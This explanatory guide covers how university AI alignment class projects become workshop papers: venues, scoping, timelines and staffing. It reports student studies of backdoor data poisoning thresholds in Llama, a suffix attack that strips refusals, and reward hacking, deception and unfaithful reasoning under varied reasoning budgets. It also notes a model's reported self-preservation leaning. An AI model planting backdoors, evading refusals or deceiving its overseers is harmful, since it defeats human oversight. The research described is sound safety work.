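# Class projects on AI alignment that become workshop papers

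## The course, the workshop and the steps between them

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what their builders and users intend, and how to notice when they do not. Several universities now teach it in courses that end with a research project, which students usually do in groups and write up as a short paper. Some groups then submit their papers to workshops, which are one-day meetings attached to large machine-learning conferences. The main conferences for these projects are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations).

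Students can do a good deal of this research because much of it needs little equipment. Meta, Google and other developers publish the weights of some of their models, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour, so a student can download a small model, retrain it and study how it works internally. Companies that keep their weights private sell access by the query. The 19 papers in Harvard's *Student Final Projects* (2025) show what a class can do with both kinds of access. In one project, students retrained 175 copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, with varying shares of poisoned data to find out how much it takes to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for unwanted behaviour. They estimated that the trigger works half the time when 3.6% of the training data is poisoned. In another, students collected answers to 4,410 prompts from seven language models and trained a classifier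 that identified which model had produced an answer 89% of the time.

Small models limit what a class can conclude. A third Harvard project tested an attack that adds an optimised string of text to a prompt so that the model drops its refusals. The attack worked on Gemma 3 models (Google's open family) with one to four billion parameters, while those with 12 billion or more resisted it. A group that could run only the smallest models would have reported a weakness that the larger ones do not share.

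### What a workshop is

A small team of researchers organizes each workshop, with at most eight people at any of the three conferences. The team writes a proposal of a few pages with a topic, a list of speakers and a plan for the day. Workshop chairs appointed by the conference then choose among the proposals with the help of reviewers. For its December 2026 meetings in Sydney, Paris and Atlanta, NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of 454 valid proposals, or a little over a fifth. ICML (2026) received 247 proposals and ran 44 workshops in July.

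Those odds apply to whole workshops, and each workshop team judges its own papers, but the odds affect which workshops exist in a given year. The chairs at ICML warn proposers that "AI Safety" is too broad a topic to stand out, and they favour themes in their first or second year over long-running series. A teacher therefore can't count on last year's workshop coming back, and a student with an alignment paper has to look under narrower titles. The NeurIPS list for 2026 includes "Interpretability as a Science", "Trustworthy AI Evaluation" and "Agents in the Wild", any of which could suit a class project on the right question.

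A workshop day consists of seven to nine hours of talks, panels and posters. In *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026*, Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues (2026) say the purpose is informal discussion of work in progress and future directions, and they tell organisers to leave more room for posters and open discussion than past workshops did. Most student papers are presented as posters. The 2026 workshops at all three conferences are in person, so an acceptance usually means that someone in the group has to travel. Workshop contributors can apply to ICLR for financial assistance.

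Workshop papers are short. The Actionable Interpretability workshop (2025), held at ICML, limited short papers to four pages and long papers to eight, excluding references and appendices. NeurIPS workshops usually set these limits at four and nine pages. Examples include the calls from the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025), which covers explaining neural networks through their internal states, and the AI-Native Academia workshop's *AI-Native Academia @ NeurIPS 2026* (2026). The Combining Theory and Benchmarks workshop (2026) at ICML also invited "tiny papers" of up to two pages.

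ICLR's workshop rules come closest to describing a class project. *Guidance for ICLR 2026 Workshop Proposals* (Araujo, Dieng and colleagues, 2025) encourages every workshop to open a track for tiny or short papers. The track is meant for modest work, such as a follow-up experiment on a published paper, a re-analysis of one, or a test of a simple idea that nobody has published. It is also meant to reach authors outside the usual conference circuit. The track is closed to AI-generated papers, though authors may use AI assistance. Harvard's course encouraged students to use generative AI as much as they could on their projects, so a group from such a course would need to be sure that the thinking and most of the writing are its own.

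Workshop review is lighter than review at the main conference. The main-track handbook for NeurIPS (2026) allows nine pages of content and requires an anonymised manuscript and a completed checklist on matters such as reproducibility and ethics. Reviewers report to area chairs, who report to senior area chairs, and authors get a rebuttal period to answer criticism. Workshop organisers have no such hierarchy. They recruit reviewers themselves, sometimes through an open form, and Zamzmi and colleagues ask them to find enough people for three reviews per paper, with nobody reviewing more than three papers. The Actionable Interpretability organisers kept reviews anonymous on both sides but had no rebuttal phase, so authors could not correct a reviewer's misreading. Workshop reviewers also judge papers differently, because the workshop exists for unfinished work. Acceptance is some evidence that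 people in the area found a paper worth discussing, but much weaker evidence that its result is right.

### What non-archival means

All workshop papers at NeurIPS are non-archival, meaning that the conference does not include them in its published proceedings. A group can therefore present a four-page paper in December, spend the spring on the experiments it had no time for, and send a full paper to a conference. The Actionable Interpretability organisers explicitly told authors that they could submit accepted papers to other venues.

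The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's call for papers, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026), was open to unpublished work, papers under review at NeurIPS and papers already accepted to ICML's main conference. NeurIPS is stricter about previously accepted conference papers, and Zamzmi and colleagues tell organisers to exclude work that has already appeared at a machine-learning conference. The difference hardly matters for a class project, which has not appeared anywhere, but student posters at the ICML workshop may hang beside finished conference papers.

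Most non-archival papers are still public. ICLR requires organisers to post every accepted workshop paper on OpenReview, the website that handles submissions for all three conferences, while NeurIPS lets each workshop decide. Students' names and any errors in their papers will therefore probably remain findable.

Some workshops outside these three conferences work differently. One call on the website of ACL, the Association for Computational Linguistics, lists two kinds of submission. Archival papers of up to eight pages go into the association's permanent anthology and cannot be published elsewhere. Extended abstracts of two pages are non-archival. A group that chooses the archival option for a half-finished project cannot publish that result again, so it is worth checking a call's archival status before anything else. It is also worth checking the later venue's rules on prior publication.

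### Why students want one

A workshop paper lets strangers check a student's research, including the question they chose, the experiments they ran and how they dealt with the results, while a transcript records only that they took a course on AI safety. People who select candidates for PhD programmes, research fellowships and jobs at AI laboratories often look for evidence of research ability, and few applicants at this stage have a full conference publication. The staff of the Harvard course put students' papers and posters on its website and encouraged students to write posts for LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers discuss their work; students wrote 11. In *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, head teaching assistant Roy Rinberg says he thinks this visibility improves students' résumés and so helps them do more work in the field. This is one teacher's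 judgement, unsupported by admissions or hiring figures.

His example also shows that students can make class work visible without a workshop. A web page or a forum post takes less time and has no acceptance decision. A workshop adds written criticism from a few people who did not teach the course, and a day among researchers who care about the same narrow problem. For a student who has never met anyone in the area, that day may matter more than the line on the résumé.

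### What courses ask for at the end of term

The final assignment varies considerably across five courses with public descriptions: Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025), Princeton's *COS 598A* (2025), Stanford's *CS120* (2025), UC San Diego's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI* (2025) and a course at the Shibaura Institute of Technology in Tokyo that Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen (2026) describe in *Beyond Prompting*.

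| Course | Length of term | Final work | Share of grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard, CS 2881R | One semester, autumn 2025 | Paper of 5 to 10 pages in NeurIPS style, and a poster | Not given in the syllabus |
| Princeton University, COS 598A | One semester, spring 2025 | Proposal of 3 to 4 pages, presentation, final paper | 50% (10 + 15 + 25) |
| Stanford, CS120 | One quarter, autumn 2025 | Written project: experiments, a literature review or policy recommendations | One third, plus one twelfth for two peer reviews |
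| UC San Diego, DSC 291 | One quarter, autumn 2025 | Two-page proposal, short check-in, 15-minute talk, written report | 25% |
| Tan and colleagues, Shibaura | Seven weeks, 2024 | Presentation and a paper-style report of more than two pages | 50% |

Harvard's assignment is the closest to a workshop submission. Its students wrote in a conference's own format. Papers at the short end of the range are a page over the usual four-page limit, and those at the long end are about a page over the limit for long papers, so in form at least, the groups only have editing left to do. Stanford's teachers deliberately aim lower. They tell students that they don't expect projects to match published work, and they accept literature reviews and policy papers so that people without a technical background can take the course. A good literature review can earn full marks there and still have no obvious place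 at a workshop for new results.

Students have less time for research than the length of the term suggests. Harvard's course ran for a semester of thirteen lectures, but staff assigned the final project in early November and collected papers about four weeks later, on 3 December. At UC San Diego, students had five and a half weeks between the proposal deadline and the final report, with weekly homework due for part of that time. Princeton's teams had the longest of the three, about eight and a half weeks from proposal to final paper, and the project counted for half their grade. For a paper meant for a workshop, the number of weeks for the project probably matters more than whether the university runs on quarters or semesters.

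Two of the courses also give students practice with the kind of review a submitted paper will face. Stanford grades students on the quality of the reviews they write for each other. At Princeton, panels of students debated published papers as proponents and critics, and the audience scored each paper before and after the debate on a scale modelled on conference reviewing. The instructors asked critics to name the missing experiment instead of calling the evidence unconvincing, a habit that is also useful for checking one's own draft.

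The 35 students in the Shibaura course worked in seven groups. They did no programming labs and instead wrote plans for evaluating a risk, covering who could be harmed, how to test for the harm, what would count as success and which remedy to try. One group developed its project into a peer-reviewed paper at an ICLR 2025 workshop, although this course seems the least likely of the five to produce research. Tan and colleagues call the case anecdotal, and one group is too few to tell how often this could happen again. It does show that a well-argued plan from a class can lead to a workshop paper if some of the students keep working on it after the course ends.

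### The order of the work

The steps from idea to submission usually follow the same order. A group chooses a question small enough to answer in the weeks it has and agrees on a plan with a supervisor. It runs the experiment, checks whether simpler explanations could account for the result, and writes up what it found, including whatever failed. The members decide whose names go on the paper and in what order. Then they find a workshop whose topic fits, cut the paper to its page limit, submit it, and revise it in response to the reviews.

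Four terms come up at nearly every step. A *baseline* is the simplest alternative method, or the level of chance, that a result must beat to mean anything. In the Harvard project that traced answers back to seven models, random guessing would be right about 14% of the time if each model supplied an equal share of the answers, so the 89% has to be compared with that. A *control condition* is a run identical to the experiment except for the one factor under test. For example, to learn whether a hint in the prompt changes a model's answer, researchers ask the same question again without the hint. A *null result* is an experiment that finds no detectable effect, which can mean that there is no effect or that the experiment was too small to detect it. A *preprint* is a paper posted publicly, usually on arXiv, before or without peer review. NeurIPS allows preprints, and its paper template has a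 setting for non-anonymous versions posted online, so a group can share its work under its own names and still submit an anonymous copy.

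## Choosing a question that ten weeks can answer

A group has to choose its question early, when its members know least about how long the work will take. Counting the available weeks first helps.

### Counting the weeks

A quarter lasts ten weeks, and roughly half of them go on work other than experiments. A realistic plan looks like this:

| Week | Work |
|---|---|
| 1 | Find partners, pick an area |
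| 2 | Get access to a model and computing time; run published code unchanged |
| 3 | Pilot experiment and short proposal |
| 4–6 | Main experiment |
| 7 | Reruns and missing controls |
| 8–9 | Writing |
| 10 | Poster or talk |

The plan leaves five weeks for experiments. The pilot, a small version that shows whether the full experiment will work, takes one week and the reruns take another, so the main experiment gets three. The plan is an estimate, and a group with an experienced programmer may need less time for set-up.

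Real course calendars are often tighter. Harvard's groups wrote their proposals about halfway through their four weeks, which left about two weeks, including Thanksgiving, for everything else. The staff saved them some time by holding the poster session a week after the papers were due. At Princeton University, teams had a little under seven weeks between the proposal and the final talks, including a week of spring recess, and another thirteen days to finish their papers.

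A semester course can give projects more time if they start early. *Deeper Learning By Doing* (Raschka, 2021) describes a fifteen-week deep learning course at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. Students form groups in the first weeks of term and hand in a proposal two or three weeks later, which leaves them about ten weeks. They therefore choose a topic before they have learned much of the material. Raschka shows them anonymised proposals from earlier years to make this less daunting, and reports that every group has found a project it wanted to do.

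Counting in weeks also overstates the time available, because students take other courses. In the official course evaluation from Harvard (2025), the 32 students who answered reported a mean of 5.5 hours a week on coursework outside class, including the reading. One student estimated that the projects and experiments took 10 to 15 hours in total. If three students each spent five hours a week on a project for five weeks, they would put in 75 hours, or about two weeks' work for one full-time researcher. A teacher who suspects that a question is too big can ask whether one competent person could answer it in two weeks.

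Several students in the same evaluation asked for earlier notice of the final project. One had already committed to another team project that term and had not planned for a second. The first recommendation for future years from Rinberg, the head teaching assistant, is to start the project earlier.

### One claim, one measurement, one comparison

In 75 hours a group can test one thing properly. It should be able to write its question as one sentence that names one claim, one measurement and one comparison. The claim is a statement that could turn out to be false. The measurement is the number the group will compute, and the comparison is the number the group will compare it with.

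"Are language models honest about their reasoning?" doesn't specify a claim, a measurement or a comparison. One Harvard group got much closer. It put hints into its prompts to see whether the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, which researchers call *chain of thought*, would still reflect how the models reached their answers. In their abstract, which appears in Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025), the students report a large gap between the two with simple wrong hints and a smaller one with complex hints, which a model can use only by reasoning through several steps. This can be put as a single question: do models leave simple hints out of their reasoning more often than complex ones? The claim is that they do. The measurement could be the share of answers that follow the hint without mentioning it, and the comparison is between simple and complex hints on the same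 questions. If a group has to add a second claim to its question with "and", it has two projects.

Either answer to the question should also be worth reporting. The group can check this before running anything by writing the last sentence of its abstract twice, once for each outcome. "Can we build a better detector of misinformation?" usually fails the check, because few people need to know that a new method from a class project doesn't work. "Does this published detector still work on another company's model?" passes, because people who use the detector would learn either that it works on more models or that it doesn't transfer.

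The question also has to allow a pilot in the first week or two of research. A pilot runs the whole experiment on a tiny scale, perhaps with twenty prompts and one model, but includes both sides of the comparison and the real scoring code. *Do a sanity check on your experiments* (Reiter, 2025) recommends reading some of the data, model outputs and scores by hand, because wrong data, models that cheat and bugs in code are all fairly common. Reiter estimates that an hour or two of this catches many such problems and can save weeks or months of work on a faulty experiment. *My most common advice for junior researchers* (2026) gives the same advice. If a bug takes up three of a group's ten weeks, the group would lose its whole main experiment, whereas a doctoral student could make up the time later.

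### When to cut the question and when to change it

Students need a rule that sets a date for dropping an idea that isn't working, because beginners have trouble judging when one has failed. Neel Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind and was a guest lecturer on the Harvard course, warns in *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025) that novices often become convinced of a research direction well before they learn to doubt bad ones.

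By the end of week three of the ten-week plan, the pilot should have produced a number for each side of the comparison, from outputs that the members have read themselves. If it has, the group uses the pilot's running time to estimate how long the full experiment will take. For example, if one training run takes an hour on a rented machine, 175 runs take a little over a week of continuous computing, which fits into three weeks with room for mistakes. If the full experiment would fill more than half the time left for experiments, the group cuts extra models first, then extra datasets, then extra conditions, until it fits. The group should keep its repeated runs and its control condition, since nobody can interpret the remaining numbers without them.

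If the pilot has produced no number because of a problem with code or access, the group should spend one more week on it. If the problem is the measurement, the group should change its question at once. The members may disagree about how to score the same output, or the model may do the task so badly that no difference could show up, and more time rarely fixes either of these. The quickest change is to reproduce the published result that the project started from. At Stanford, where a literature review counts as a final project, a group could also turn the reading it has already done into a review. After week five, groups should only cut scope, because a new question would have two weeks of experiments and no pilot.

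Nanda's own rule is much faster. A researcher who has learned nothing in two hours should try another approach, and after two or three dead ends can pick another problem. That suits one person exploring alone. A group with a written proposal and a supervisor can't change its topic that often, but it can use the two-hour limit during the pilot week to choose between methods.

### Extended replications and open-ended projects

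At midterm, Harvard's students replicated one of five papers that the staff suggested, with a small change of their own, such as different prompts, another model or another dataset. For the final project they could do a longer replication, as the chain-of-thought group did, or choose an open-ended research question. If they chose a question, staff put more weight on a meaningful *theory of change* (an account of how the research would lead to a real improvement in safety), well-thought-out evaluations and a proper literature review.

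The replication fits the calendar better. The published paper supplies a claim, a measurement, often the code, and a known result the group can use to check its own set-up. Rinberg also likes it for grading, because recreating a paper's main figure takes real work but is easy to check. The required change means that students can't just run a coding agent on somebody's repository, though he expects AI tools may one day make even this too easy. Harvard told students to expect more ambitious projects because such tools were available, so a replication with a trivial change is probably too modest already.

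Rinberg also thinks replication is useful to the field. In his view, many AI safety papers read as though somebody tried something and it worked, and universities are well placed to test how robust those results are and when they fail. A class with a dozen or more groups could check many of them in one term.

The staff designed the open-ended project to prepare students for longer work, so it suits those who want to continue after the course. Grading the plan and the evaluations more heavily than the result is also fair when groups have only four weeks, because a careful group can do well with an unfinished experiment. But the first weeks are demanding. Before its pilot, a group has to review the literature, devise a measurement and argue that the answer matters, and it has no published number to check its code against.

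In practice the two kinds overlap. Rinberg cites a project on "AI psychosis", the worry that chatbots reinforce users' delusional beliefs, as an example of the open-ended kind. But the students began by reproducing an existing evaluation on four leading models. They then measured how far long conversations drift in meaning and tested three ways to stop models from confirming delusions, the best of which reduced confirmation by 47%. This approach is probably the best default for students aiming at a workshop, because it gives them a tested measurement early on and something to report if their own idea fails.

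### What a proposal should make students write down

Each group at Harvard wrote a one-page proposal, shared it with the rest of the course, and had to meet a teaching assistant once. Most students didn't seem to read each other's proposals, and Rinberg concluded that the proposals helped mainly by making people write something down. He suggests that a future course could require students to comment on one or two other projects, which would be easier with an earlier start.

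Princeton University asks for much more. Teams of two or three write their three to four pages in the form of a short grant proposal and have to cover seven points:

- the problem and why it is important
- the existing literature, and what is new about the approach
- what would follow if the team solved the problem
- the hypothesis
- the data, models and metrics
- any pilot work so far
- what remains to be done, including choice points and obstacles

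The last two points are the most useful for scoping. Having to describe a pilot gives a team a reason to run one before the deadline, and Princeton's teams had more than five weeks from the first class to do so. The choice points let a team decide what it will do if something fails, before it has grown attached to the plan. But the template has no line for the comparison, so a team could state a hypothesis and a metric without deciding what result it has to beat. A teacher who borrows the template should add that line.

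A group on a four-week calendar doesn't have time to write a four-page proposal, and one page is enough for the claim, the measurement, the comparison, the pilot result and the first thing to cut. Raschka gives full marks to any two-to-three-page proposal that completes every section of the template, because the proposal is mainly a way to get feedback from the instructors. This helps with scoping, since a group loses no marks by admitting that its pilot went badly. Princeton's instructors grade how well a team makes the case for its project, which may lead teams to promise too much.

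### Lists of ideas, and the pull of fashion

Rinberg also wrote a long list of suggested projects, partly by asking other researchers for ideas. It included a benchmark for AI scams, a test of a theoretical model of how misinformation spreads, and a method for identifying which model had produced a text. About five of the 19 projects that Harvard published came from the list. Rinberg isn't sure the list was worth the effort, but on balance he thinks it was and would write one again, because students may have used the suggestions as examples of what a project should look like.

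A shorter list might do that job as well. Each entry could give the claim, the measurement, the comparison and a first pilot, which would show students what a good question looks like even if nobody took the topic. Another advantage of ideas from outside researchers is that at least one person already wants the answer.

When students chose their own topics, they preferred flashy ones from the lectures. Rinberg mentions *persona vectors*, directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits such as sycophancy. At least two of the published projects are about them. One group tested whether the geometry of these vectors predicts how different kinds of retraining interact. They reported that more similar personas affected each other more strongly, with some surprising inconsistencies.

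Popular topics are a reasonable choice for a replication, because recent methods often come with code and few people have tested their limits. They are riskier for a group that wants to be the first to do something, because well-equipped labs read the same papers and work faster than students with five hours a week.

### A question about a threshold

The Harvard project on data poisoning has about the right scope for a term. The students fine-tuned (briefly retrained) 175 copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at 16 poisoning rates, or about eleven copies per rate. They estimated that a backdoor activates half the time at a poisoning rate of 3.60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.33% to 3.82%.

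The design comes from drug testing, where researchers give different groups different doses and plot the share that responds. The dose that works for half of them is called the ED50, the term the students use for their 3.60%. A common way to describe such data is a logistic curve:

P(r) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(r − r₅₀)))

Here P(r) is the probability that training at poisoning rate r produces a working backdoor, r₅₀ is the rate at which that probability is one half, and k sets how steeply the curve rises. With a curve of this form, you only have to estimate r₅₀ and k.

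The group can report a result whatever those numbers are. A large k means there is a threshold below which the attack almost always fails and above which it almost always works. A small k means that the risk rises gradually and no rate is clearly safe. If the backdoor never activates, the threshold lies above the highest rate tested, and if it always activates, the threshold lies below the lowest. These two results are weaker because they only give a bound, and a failure at every rate could also come from a bug. To guard against both problems, the group runs a pilot, training three copies with no poisoned data and three at the highest rate. If the two sets behave alike, it finds out why before training the rest.

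The students found a steep curve, which they call a phase transition. Near the threshold, the same training data produced a backdoored model in some runs but not in others. If they had trained only one model per rate, they would have seen mixed results around 3.6% and could not have placed the threshold with any confidence. Even eleven runs at a single rate give an imprecise estimate. If the true probability of a backdoor is one half, the standard error is √(0.25/11), or about 15 percentage points. Fitting one curve to all 175 runs gives a much more precise estimate.

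On a logistic curve, the information that one run provides about r₅₀ is proportional to P(1 − P), which is 0.25 at the halfway point and about 0.02 where the backdoor works only 2% of the time. One run near the halfway point therefore provides about as much information as thirteen at the 2% point. A sensible group would start with a few widely spaced rates and use its remaining runs where the outcome changes. *Week 8* from MAIA, a student group at MIT, teaches this general habit of giving priority to the experiments that will yield the most information.

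A group can also scale this design down and still get a result, whereas a group that has built two thirds of a new method usually has nothing to report. Once a script can train and test one copy, the other 174 need computing time but little student time. Harvard reimbursed roughly $500 per final project, which would cover 175 runs at just under three dollars each. A group short of money or time could drop half the rates and still draw a curve, with a wider interval around its threshold.

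The weak point is that the dose is measured as a share of the training data. On 9 October 2025, about a month before the Harvard projects began, Davies and Gal (2025) announced results from their Oxford group's joint work with Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The full paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), describes fine-tuning the same model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and reports that a backdoor's success depends mainly on the number of poisoned samples, not their share of the data. A rate of 3.6% means 36 samples in a set of 1,000 and 360 in a set of 10,000. If the number matters most, the Harvard threshold holds for one size of training set and is little help in predicting the threshold for others.

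The curve, its steepness and the role of chance are still informative, and the students could extend the work by repeating it with a training set of another size to see whether the threshold stays the same as a percentage or as a count. But the case shows why a group should search the literature for its measurement as well as its claim. The students describe their study as the first systematic one of its kind on backdoors in language models. That may be true, but a reader who knows the October paper will still ask about the percentage first.

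### Narrowing two broader projects

Two other projects from the same class covered far more ground in the same four weeks. In "Moral Choice and Collective Reasoning", four students ran three experiments on how language models make ethical and cooperative decisions. They gave models trolley problems, in which somebody must choose who comes to harm, and reported that Anthropic's Claude leaned towards altruism and xAI's Grok towards self-preservation. They had several models debate moral questions and found that debate amplified disagreements. They also had models play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can refuse and leave both with nothing, and found that fairness norms differed between the companies' models.

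Running three experiments in four weeks leaves about nine days for each, including its controls. The debate experiment is the one to keep, since most people would expect discussion to bring views closer together. Students would test the claim that models disagree more after a debate than before it by measuring the spread of their answers to a fixed set of dilemmas. As a control, the same models would answer the dilemmas twice with no debate in between, because answers can shift when a question is repeated. A finding that debate reduces disagreement, or has no effect, would also interest anyone who plans to have models check each other's work.

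"Compute as a Safety Control" tests whether a model behaves better or worse when it can reason for longer. The students varied the reasoning budget of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the amount of text it may produce while working towards an answer. They measured reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing what the task is for), deception, and written reasoning that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. The effect differed between behaviours, and raising the budget often didn't steadily increase or reduce the misbehaviour. The students also proposed a model that picks the safest budget for each query.

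This is already a dose-response study, with the budget as the dose. But each of the three behaviours needs its own curve, and showing that a curve falls and rises again takes a lot of data at every point. With fifty answers per budget, for example, the estimated rate of a behaviour that occurs 30% of the time has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, so a dip from 30% to 22% and back could easily be noise. The narrower project would study only unfaithful reasoning, which is easy to measure by putting hints in the prompt. It would test the claim that a model with a larger budget is less likely to hide a hint by comparing the smallest and largest budgets, with a few in between if time allowed. The budget picker would have to wait, because it depends on the curves being right and a fair test of it needs new prompts that weren't used to draw them.

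Both groups handed in a paper, but breadth left them less time to make any one finding reliable.

### Advice from alignment researchers, checked against the calendar

Alignment researchers who advise beginners mostly recommend small questions too, but some of their advice assumes the learner isn't working within an academic term. Nanda suggests up to a month on the basics, then two to four weeks of throwaway projects lasting one to five days each, then more ambitious work in sprints of one to two weeks. A student who started this schedule on the first day of a quarter and spent the full month on the basics would reach the first ambitious project between weeks seven and nine, when the ten-week plan has the group doing reruns or writing.

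So the advice fits a ten-week project only if students already know the basics. Harvard's course, which 274 people filled in a form to express interest in, used an entrance task to check this. Boaz Barak, who taught it, wrote in Windows on Theory's *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025) that applicants would have to submit a "Homework Zero" reproducing a result on *emergent misalignment*, in which a model retrained on narrow examples of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. The midterm replication then served the same purpose as Nanda's throwaway projects and let students try out partners. A course that admits everyone needs to give out working code or accept smaller questions.

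Nanda's sprints do match the hours available. One to two weeks of full-time work is 40 to 80 hours, so a three-person group's 75 hours are enough for one sprint of nearly two weeks. Nanda also says that researchers often spend more than half of a project working out what is going on. If that happens, the group has fewer than 38 hours for its planned experiment, which is another reason to start from somebody else's working result.

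Similarly, he advises beginners to find a question by making a small extension to a published paper or asking a mentor for a problem, because choosing good problems takes a long time to learn. BlueDot, an organisation that helps people move into AI safety work, tells its readers to reproduce one interesting finding from a paper and add a small tweak. Its sample routine is four hours a day for five days. A student working alone for five hours a week would need four weeks to do those 20 hours, so even this modest exercise would fill most of the experimental period.

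Another source of questions is an idea that people in the field have long discussed but nobody has turned into an experiment. The researcher interviewed in *How I select alignment research projects* says that a newcomer who sees how to test such an idea can contribute something useful, and that a completely new direction is much harder. Testing a long-discussed idea is still risky for a term project, because the group has to invent the measurement as well as run the experiment. It makes sense mainly when a supervisor already has a measurement in mind.

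One piece of Nanda's advice doesn't suit students who want to publish. A reader asked him how a beginner can tell whether a question breaks new ground or only confirms something obvious. He answered that this is a matter of research taste, which comes with time, and that beginners shouldn't care. That is sound advice for learning, but workshop reviewers do care, so a group that hopes to submit needs to ask someone who already has that taste. The best person to ask may be someone who wrote the paper the group plans to extend, and the group should email them in week two.

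## Supervising a class of research projects

Few groups will get regular help from the researcher whose paper they are extending, so the course staff have to supply most of the judgement the groups lack. The staff also have other project work, only some of which grows with the number of groups.

### What the work consists of

Before term, the staff decide who gets a place, which takes longer the more people apply. If all 274 people who filled in Harvard's interest form had also applied, reviewing the applications at ten minutes each would have taken about 46 hours. *Using Large Language Models to Support High Volume Application Review* (2026) describes how one undergraduate research programme reduced this work with a language model. The model scored every applicant against a rubric and gave reasons, and the coordinator then drew up the shortlist. This is an early report, and the model's reliability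 varied between versions.

The staff also write the assignment, the rubric, the starter code and perhaps a list of topics. These take about as long for five groups as for fifty, and the next year's staff can reuse them. Then students have to find partners and groups have to find supervisors. Nearly all the remaining work is done separately for each group, which needs comments on its proposal, meetings, help when something breaks (*unblocking*), a reader for its draft and a grade. A group of four needs about as many meetings as a group of two, so the number of groups is a better guide to the supervision load than the number of students.

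### How Harvard staffed its course

Barak, who also worked part-time at OpenAI, had four teaching fellows, including Rinberg. He capped enrollment because he wanted real discussion in class and had limited money for computing. He wrote on Windows on Theory that applicants had to replicate a variant of the emergent misalignment result. The staff supplied code and instructions, offered up to $40 for computing, and set a deadline of 4 August, a month before the first lecture. They then considered each applicant's homework score, interest and background. The university counted 65 students on the course, while Rinberg counted 69.

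Because of the test, everyone who got in had already tried to run an experiment on a language model, so the fellows didn't have to teach that in November. The test also limits what other teachers can infer from Harvard's results. Rinberg believes the course would have gone less well with undergraduates, because the staff gave fairly loose guidance and relied on students who cared more about the subject than the grade. One senior undergraduate who took the course disagreed in the Harvard evaluation, writing that some Python experience was enough because students could use AI tools.

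The staff reimbursed about $50 per group for the midterm project and up to about $500 for the final one. With 19 groups, the maximum total was around $10,500, and Rinberg says most students used much less. Other courses have found sponsors. At UC San Diego, the company Thinking Machines gave students free access to Tinker, its service for retraining models.

Staff time was scarcer. About two weeks after the final project began, every group had to meet a fellow once, for 30 minutes. Rinberg thinks this worked reasonably well because students had to prepare and a supervisor who knows the field can understand a project quickly. An even split would have given each fellow about five groups, but most came to Rinberg, the fellow most involved in AI safety, and he had to hold them strictly to 30 minutes.

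### What went wrong

The four-week calendar left groups little time to act on a supervisor's advice. A group that learned at its only meeting that its measurement didn't work had about two weeks left to replace it. The staff sometimes set assignments before finishing the grading rubrics. One group in the evaluation wasn't sure how closely its midterm replication had to match the original, and asked the staff shortly before the deadline. Another student complained that requirements or deadlines changed with less than a week to go, and said this happened because one hardworking fellow devised the assignments while the rest of the staff were less engaged.

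That is one anonymous comment, and the students liked the course overall. Thirty-five of them rated it 4.43 out of 5 on average, against a department average of 3.99. Feedback on their work was the lowest-rated part of the course. The 32 who rated it gave it an average of 3.59, slightly below the department's 3.68, and nine of them called it fair or unsatisfactory. One student reported "barely any feedback", while another appreciated in-depth comments on the projects. The quality of supervision may have depended on which fellow a group saw, but the evaluation doesn't record who supervised whom.

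Students had few other chances to get comments. In September, Barak (2025) wrote in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* that weekly homework is hard to set in a course this broad, so he would assign just the two projects, plus optional experiments that groups presented in class. He also enjoyed the discussions that came from having a mix of undergraduates, graduates, scientists, engineers and law students. One student in the evaluation said the different backgrounds made it harder to form cohesive project groups.

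Rinberg recommends starting earlier and sharing rubrics early. Both changes add almost no staff time per group, since the staff do the same work sooner. His list doesn't include more feedback, which would take much more staff time.

### The hours

Harvard publicly lists 19 projects. Meeting with each group for 30 minutes would take 9.5 hours, so weekly meetings for ten weeks would take 95 hours. The table adds the other work for each group in a ten-week project. The meeting hours are calculated from the number of groups, and the rest are estimates for papers of up to ten pages.

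| Task | Hours per group | Hours for 19 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on the proposal (estimate) | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Weekly 30-minute meetings | 5 | 95 |
| Unblocking between meetings (estimate) | 2 | 38 |
| Reading and commenting on a draft (estimate) | 1 | 19 |
| Grading the paper and poster (estimate) | 1.5 | 28.5 |
| Total | 10 | 190 |

Four fellows sharing this work equally would each spend a little under five hours a week on it. If most groups go to one fellow, that person has close to a half-time job. If the estimated items take twice as long as listed in the table, the total is 285 hours.

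With a single meeting per group, as at Harvard, the total falls to about 105 hours. Three meetings per group bring it to about 124, which is probably the best use of limited time for most courses. The first would come after the pilot, the second after the main experiment and the third when the group has a draft. A group may still get stuck between meetings and tell nobody. Zeng, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Applied Machine Learning for Games*, describe a graduate course at the University of Southern California in which every team updated the instructors on its progress each week after the lecture. A few written lines a week would serve the same purpose and take a supervisor a minute or two to read.

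Draft reviews are easy to drop because they come at the busiest time. Nineteen drafts take 19 hours to read, and the reading has to be done within a few days for the groups to have time to use the comments. The evidence for keeping the reviews comes from a compulsory master's course at the University of Amsterdam, where groups spend four weeks full-time reproducing published papers on topics such as fairness and transparency in AI. *Reproducibility as a Mechanism for Teaching Fairness, Accountability, Confidentiality, and Transparency* (Lucic, Bleeker and colleagues, 2021) reports that comments on a draft halfway through significantly improved the final reports, though this is the teachers' own judgement, with no comparison group. Another way to limit reading appears in *project D rubric*, from a capstone course, which lets students attach an appendix but warns them not to expect the staff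 to read it. The main paper therefore has to meet every requirement by itself.

### Larger groups

The quickest way to save hours is to have fewer groups. The next table uses the same ten hours per group for 72 students, the size of Raschka's deep learning class.

| Students per group | Groups | Staff hours | Staff hours per student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36 | 360 | 5 |
| 3 | 24 | 240 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 18 | 180 | 2.5 |
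| 8 | 9 | 90 | 1.25 |

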